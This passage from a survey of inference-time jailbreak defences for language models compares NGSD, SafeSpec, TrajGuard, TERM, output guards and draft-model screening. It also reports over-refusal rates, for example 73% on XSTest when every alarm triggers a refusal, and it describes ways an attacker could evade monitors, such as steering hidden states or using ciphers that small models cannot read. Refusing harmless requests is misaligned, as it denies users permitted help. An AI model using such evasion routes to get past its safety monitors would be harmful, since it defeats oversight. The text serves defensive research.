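Here $\tau$ sets how slowly the total leaks. When the total $v$ reaches a threshold, the expert steers one token using SafeDecoding's formula, and $v$ resets. The "single neuron" in the title is this running total, which imitates a nerve cell building up charge until it fires. It is not a neuron inside the target model.

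The design appears to need recognition from both models. With two possible tokens and a strength of 0.1, even an expert certain to refuse changes the outcome only if the target's refusal probability is above 0.44. At a strength of 0.9, an expert with a refusal probability of 0.56 can produce a refusal even if the target would never refuse. A disguise that makes the target rate the prompt as low-risk therefore leaves the expert with almost no effect.

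In the tests, though, the rating contributed little to safety. When Shen and colleagues removed it and fixed the strength at 0.75, the attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna was 0% for GCG and AutoDAN and 2% for PAIR, slightly lower than with the full method. The rating mainly prevents unnecessary steering of ordinary answers.

Their comparison also helps to separate recognition from steering, because three of the defences used the same TinyLlama expert on Vicuna:

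| Steering rule | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | 20 prefilled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 76% | 86% | 67% |
| SafeDecoding's rule | 92% | 16% | 2% | 58% |
| SSD | 24% | 28% | 10% | 32% |
| NGSD | 4% | 6% | 2% | 4% |

An expert that complied with the GCG prompts throughout probably could not have reduced their ASR to 4%. SSD's weaker results on Vicuna may therefore be due more to how SSD steers than to poor recognition, which had seemed a good explanation. NGSD can intervene at any point, so its expert may have recognised the harm in the answer rather than in the prompt.

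The judge, Qwen-max, rated how harmful the answers were, so harmless nonsense would also count as a successful defence. SSD did worse here than in its own paper, where its ASR with 20 prefilled tokens was about 10%. NGSD lowered Vicuna's accuracy on GSM8K from 21.5% to 17.8%, though SSD lowered it further, to 13.6%.

### A safety detector inside the target model

SafeSpec, the defence that Xu and colleagues compared with SecDecoding, uses a small classifier called the safety head to judge harm, instead of the small draft model. The draft model still proposes the text one passage at a time, and the target model grades each passage for correctness. During grading, the safety head reads the target's hidden state at the last token of the passage and produces a score between 0 and 1. The target has to process the passage anyway, so the head adds almost no computation. For the 32-billion-parameter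 Qwen3 model, the head has about 13 million parameters.

If the score is below 0.4, SafeSpec discards the passage and inserts a reminder telling the model to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to refuse. The draft model then writes 20 alternative passages, and SafeSpec keeps the one with the highest safety score. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being safe, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is safe is

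$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If the small model has a 10% chance of writing something safe on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts, but a 1% chance per attempt gives only 18%. The reminder is meant to raise this per-attempt chance, $p$. Removing it raised the average ASR on Qwen3-32B from 7% to 44%, while keeping it but allowing only one attempt gave 27%. SafeSpec therefore still depends on the small model writing something safe when reminded, though no longer on it noticing the danger unprompted.

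Of the seven attacks in the test, only DeepInception was in the head's training data. On the other six, SafeSpec reduced the average ASR from 66% to 8% for Qwen3-32B and from 56% to 8% for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The highest ASRs with SafeSpec were 13% for ReNeLLM on Qwen3 and 14% for CodeChameleon on DeepSeek. These results suggest that the head learned to recognise more than DeepInception stories.

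However, Xu and colleagues trained the head to reproduce the safe or unsafe labels that a guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, gave to partial answers, so the head may have inherited the guard's mistakes. The head also works better when it reads later layers of the target model. Heads that read layer 4 or 8 of the 64 layers left an average ASR of about 15%, while those at layer 16 or later left 4% to 7%.

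The head is also far too sensitive to use alone. When every alarm led to an immediate refusal, the ASR on Qwen3 fell to 1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose to 73%. Letting the model reconsider in a second attempt reduced over-refusal to 10% but let some attacks through again. Much of SafeSpec's ability to tell harmful requests from alarming but harmless ones therefore comes from the second attempt.

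The 73% is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that SafeSpec raised an average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt, which means at most 32% of the prompts can have triggered an alarm. The two measurements may come from different settings or sets of prompts, but the head's true false-alarm rate is uncertain.

### Watching the answer develop

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) continuously monitor the target model's hidden states. They found that jailbreak prompts often produce hidden states similar to those of harmless prompts, but that the states move towards those typical of harmful requests as the answer becomes specific.

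To measure this movement, they recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. At each of eight selected layers, they summarised the two groups by their averages and their spread. For every new token, TrajGuard calculates

$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each $d$ is the distance from the current hidden state to one group's average, adjusted for the group's spread. A positive $r$ means that the state is closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard smooths this score over layers and recent tokens. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and asks a judge whether the text so far is safe. By default the judge is the target model itself, with a special instruction. If it answers "safe", the score resets and generation continues.

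The set-up uses plain instructions to describe the two groups. Liu and colleagues did use some jailbreaks to choose the layers, but none that shared a template with the test prompts. They then tested twelve attacks on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared TrajGuard with two guard models that read only the prompt. These are the ASRs averaged over the four models:

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 on the prompt | Qwen3Guard-8B on the prompt | TrajGuard |
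|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 29% | 29% | 19% | 14% |
| DeepInception | 78% | 60% | 34% | 14% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 79% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| All twelve | 65% | 23% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's overall advantage over Qwen3Guard is small, and on Mistral-7B Qwen3Guard was slightly better. TrajGuard's gain is largest on prompts that conceal the request most. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of the successful cipher attacks because it received only encoded text, whereas the target model has to decode the text before it can answer.

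GPT-4o judged the reported results, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer received the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. A looser rule would have given higher ASRs. The answers also seem to have ended after about 128 tokens, which may be too early for the worst of a DeepInception story to appear. TrajGuard detected most attacks within 18 to 33 tokens but needed an average of 86 for DeepInception, and SecDecoding's signal would have nearly faded by then.

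### Cheap checks before expensive ones

TrajGuard is a staged defence, in which a test that takes little compute checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to one that takes more. Such a system stops an answer only if both stages flag it. Suppose the first stage flags 99% of attacks and 20% of harmless requests, and the second confirms 95% of those attacks but only 5% of those harmless requests. Together they stop 94% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the second clears most of them, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

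In tests on Vicuna, TrajGuard stopped an additional 18.4% of harmless requests without the judge and 1.0% with it. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no first stage, gave the same rate of false alarms but added about 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for TrajGuard with both stages. On ordinary instructions, TrajGuard called the judge for about one prompt in 17.

The second stage caused some of the remaining failures. When Liu and colleagues replaced the target's own judgement with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of the cipher and DeepInception attacks, the ASR for these attacks fell to between 0% and 10%, depending on the target. The first stage must therefore have flagged many of the attacks that had succeeded before, and the target then let them through. Because the replacement was trained on the same types of attack, the lower rates don't measure performance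 on unfamiliar ones.

An auxiliary pair could also serve as the first stage, with its divergence triggering a stronger check instead of steering the answer. False alarms and badly aimed signals would then do less harm, but the design would still depend on small models, because an attack that produced no divergence would never reach the stronger check. TrajGuard avoids this by taking its first signal from the target, but it needs access to the target's hidden states, which outsiders do not have for closed models. Liu and colleagues also expect that new attacks may require recalibrating the two reference groups, and that an attacker who knows the details could search for prompts that keep the hidden states in the harmless region.

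### Intervening without a detector of harm

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, go further and use no classifier, small expert or examples of harmful hidden states while the model is answering. Their signal comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For attention weights $p_i$ over $K$ tokens, they calculate the entropy

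$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when all the attention falls on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM compares the entropy during the answer with its value at the end of the prompt. A sustained rise increases a control value $C_t$ between 0 and 1.

This value changes what one layer of the model does. Normally a layer adds an update to the hidden state. TERM multiplies the update by

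$$\omega_t = \mathrm{clip}\,(1 - \beta C_t,\, -1,\, 1)$$

so that a small $C_t$ leaves the layer almost unchanged and a large one reverses its effect. In the settings for Llama-3.1-8B, $\beta$ is 9, and the reversal is complete once $C_t$ reaches 0.22. According to the formulas, a single token can be enough if the rise in entropy at that token is about 0.3 times its recent typical size. In practice TERM must often act more like a switch than a gradual adjustment.

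Across seven attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama-3.1-8B went from blocking 38% of prompts to 97%, Qwen2.5-7B from 41% to 98% and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 89%. All three also refused fewer harmless requests. It is surprising that reversing a layer's update makes a model both safer and more willing to answer harmless questions, and Dang and colleagues do not claim that high entropy means harm. Whatever separates harmful requests from harmless ones must already be present in the target model. The method needs the comparison with the prompt to tell them apart. Without it, the model still blocked 94% of attacks but refused 78% of harmless requests.

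The benefit is much less consistent in other models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the blocked share rose from 45% to 87%, but for the 8-billion-parameter one it rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%. Of all attack prompts used on the 14-billion-parameter version, TERM blocked 15.9% that had previously succeeded but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. The 8.6% corresponds to $h$ in the earlier equation for the ASR of a defended model, and it cancels more than half of the gain.

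TERM requires no training on attacks, but the test attacks were not entirely new to it. Dang and colleagues compared layers for the intervention using two of the seven attacks (GCG and one other) and XSTest, all of which also appear in the main results. They left multi-turn attacks and attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

Results from TERM and TrajGuard are also hard to compare. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B blocked none of the cipher prompts in the TERM tests, while in the TrajGuard tests only 20% of such prompts succeeded. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge, but they defined success differently and prepared their own prompts.

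### Judging the answer instead of the prompt

Checking a model's answer can be easier than checking the request, because an attacker can disguise the request but normally needs an answer they can use. A request written in cipher or as a story within a story may still produce instructions in plain language. Checking the answer also requires less guesswork about what the model might write. But the answer is no easier to judge if the attacker asks for it in code as well, or collects harmless-looking pieces over several conversations.

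Xu and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea. The target wrote a complete answer, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard then read it and replaced it with a fixed refusal if it seemed unsafe:

| Target | Defence | Average ASR | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Guard on the finished answer | 2% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | SafeSpec | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-70B | Guard on the finished answer | 3% | 25% |
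| DeepSeek-70B | SafeSpec | 7% | 12% |

This guard is smaller than any model in SecDecoding's pairs, yet no attack succeeded in more than 6% of cases. DeepInception succeeded in 2% of cases on one target and 6% on the other. In the TrajGuard tests, attacks succeeded in an average of 34% of cases when the 8-billion-parameter version of the same guard read only the prompts. The targets and scoring differed, but the guard with far more parameters did much worse. Small size seems to matter much less when the guard can read the harmful text.

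Xu and colleagues do not name the judge that scored the answers in these tests. If it was another version of Qwen3Guard, which they also used to label SafeSpec's training data, the guard would have had an unfair advantage. The judge might miss the same harmful answers as the guard and count them as safe. An independent judge could find a higher ASR.

The guard's false alarms are a more certain weakness. It blocked over a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests, and each one received only a standard refusal. Users also have to wait until the guard has read the complete answer. TrajGuard avoids that delay, as does the earlier method of asking the model about its own answer partway through, but both have to judge unfinished text.

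### Making use of small models that are deceived

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, try to get the benefit of checking an answer without first running the large model. They give the prompt to a very small model, which writes 20 draft answers. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, then reads the prompt together with each draft. If it flags more than 15% of the drafts, the system does not send the prompt to the large model.

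If a jailbreak works on the small model in this design, the drafts contain harmful material that the guard can detect, whereas in SecDecoding the same jailbreak would leave the target unprotected. A refusal in a draft also counts as a sign of a harmful prompt. The design fails mainly when the small model neither produces harmful material nor refuses, for example because it cannot read an encoded request and writes harmless nonsense.

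Cai and colleagues first examined how often attacks on large models also work on small ones. They used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to create 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models, then collected 4.23 million answers from six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, the small models almost never produced anything unsafe. With GCG prompts, the share of unsafe answers varied widely. Some prompts produced none, but many produced at least a few in 20. Generating more answers per prompt barely increased the share.

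This approach is limited by the prompts that produce no unsafe draft, since drawing more drafts cannot help if the attack does not transfer. Cai and colleagues also regard even one unsafe draft in 20 as a warning, but the 15% threshold means that the guard has to flag at least four.

The defence itself used the two smallest kinds of model, with 125 and 135 million parameters. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone, the version with the 125-million-parameter model reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. The reduction was 57% for GCG but only 7.74% for AutoDAN. The average leaves out PAIR, although PAIR was part of the transfer study, so it doesn't measure how well the method works on requests that a second language model has rewritten.

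They also report 17.38% fewer misses than when the same guard read the target's real answer. That comparison may be unfair to the guard reading real answers, because the formula counts every jailbreak prompt it allows as a miss, apparently even if the target refused and there was nothing harmful to block.

Because the drafts are quick to produce, detection took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. When the guard had to wait for the large model, detection took more than five minutes in the slowest case. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%, but these were ordinary questions and tasks. A small model with little safety training might write something alarming in response to an XSTest question about killing a Python process, and the method would block the question.

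An attacker could also look for prompts that only the large model understands. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models have different vocabularies. That may be true for suffixes built token by token, but the argument is weaker for ciphers, because very small models may be unable to read them whatever vocabulary they use.

### When small models also draft the text

Small draft models can create a safety problem of their own if part of what they write reaches the user. Ordinary speculative decoding prevents this by checking every token. If the draft model gives a token the probability $p$ and the target gives it $q$, the system accepts the token with probability

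$$\min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. The final text then follows the target's probabilities exactly. At temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding, the system accepts a draft token only if the target would have chosen it too.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (June 2026) tested whether this guarantee holds in practice. It trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers and paired it with an unchanged target. All 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with a normal draft model. In the main comparisons, which used targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, rounding in the calculations made about 9% of the texts differ from what the target wrote alone, but this hardly ever changed whether the model refused. The study used only one software system and did not test sampling at higher temperatures.

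Many systems relax this check to gain speed. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested six such methods with an 8-billion-parameter target. Alone, the Qwen3 target resisted 89.5% of the jailbreak prompts, and its 0.6-billion-parameter draft model resisted 19.5%. The combination kept 78% of the target's advantage over the draft model, averaged over the six methods, including some very loose settings. That corresponds to an attack success rate of about 26%, compared with 10.5% for the target alone. The same calculation for the Llama pair gives about 34%, compared with 8.5%. On mathematics problems, both combinations kept over 90% of the target's advantage, so a test of ordinary performance could easily miss the loss of safety.

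The study explains the difference with a bound on how much a relaxed check can change the average result:

$$\left|\text{change in score}\right| \le \sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t \cdot I_t$$

$\mathrm{TV}_t$ is the distance between the relaxed system's probabilities and the target's at token $t$, and $I_t$ is the largest effect the choice of that token can have on the outcome. Both tend to be large for the first tokens, so the proposed remedy checks early tokens strictly and later ones more loosely. It reduced attack success by up to 92.4% compared with the relaxed methods and kept nearly all of their speed. However, *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* also tested one relaxed rule and found no significant loss of safety, so the risk depends on how much the system relaxes the check.

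SafeSpec accepts whole passages that the target model grades as correct, so it also lacks the guarantee that exact checking provides. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the underlying method without the safety head raised the success rate of the H-CoT attack on the DeepSeek model from 46% to 74%. With the full SafeSpec method, the rate was 6%.

Both studies of speculative decoding used ordinary small models as draft models or, in one test, a deliberately harmful one. Neither tested a small expert trained to refuse, which SecDecoding's faster version and SSD use. Checking such an expert's proposals less strictly might add unnecessary refusals, or might let through a harmful opening when an attack deceives the expert.
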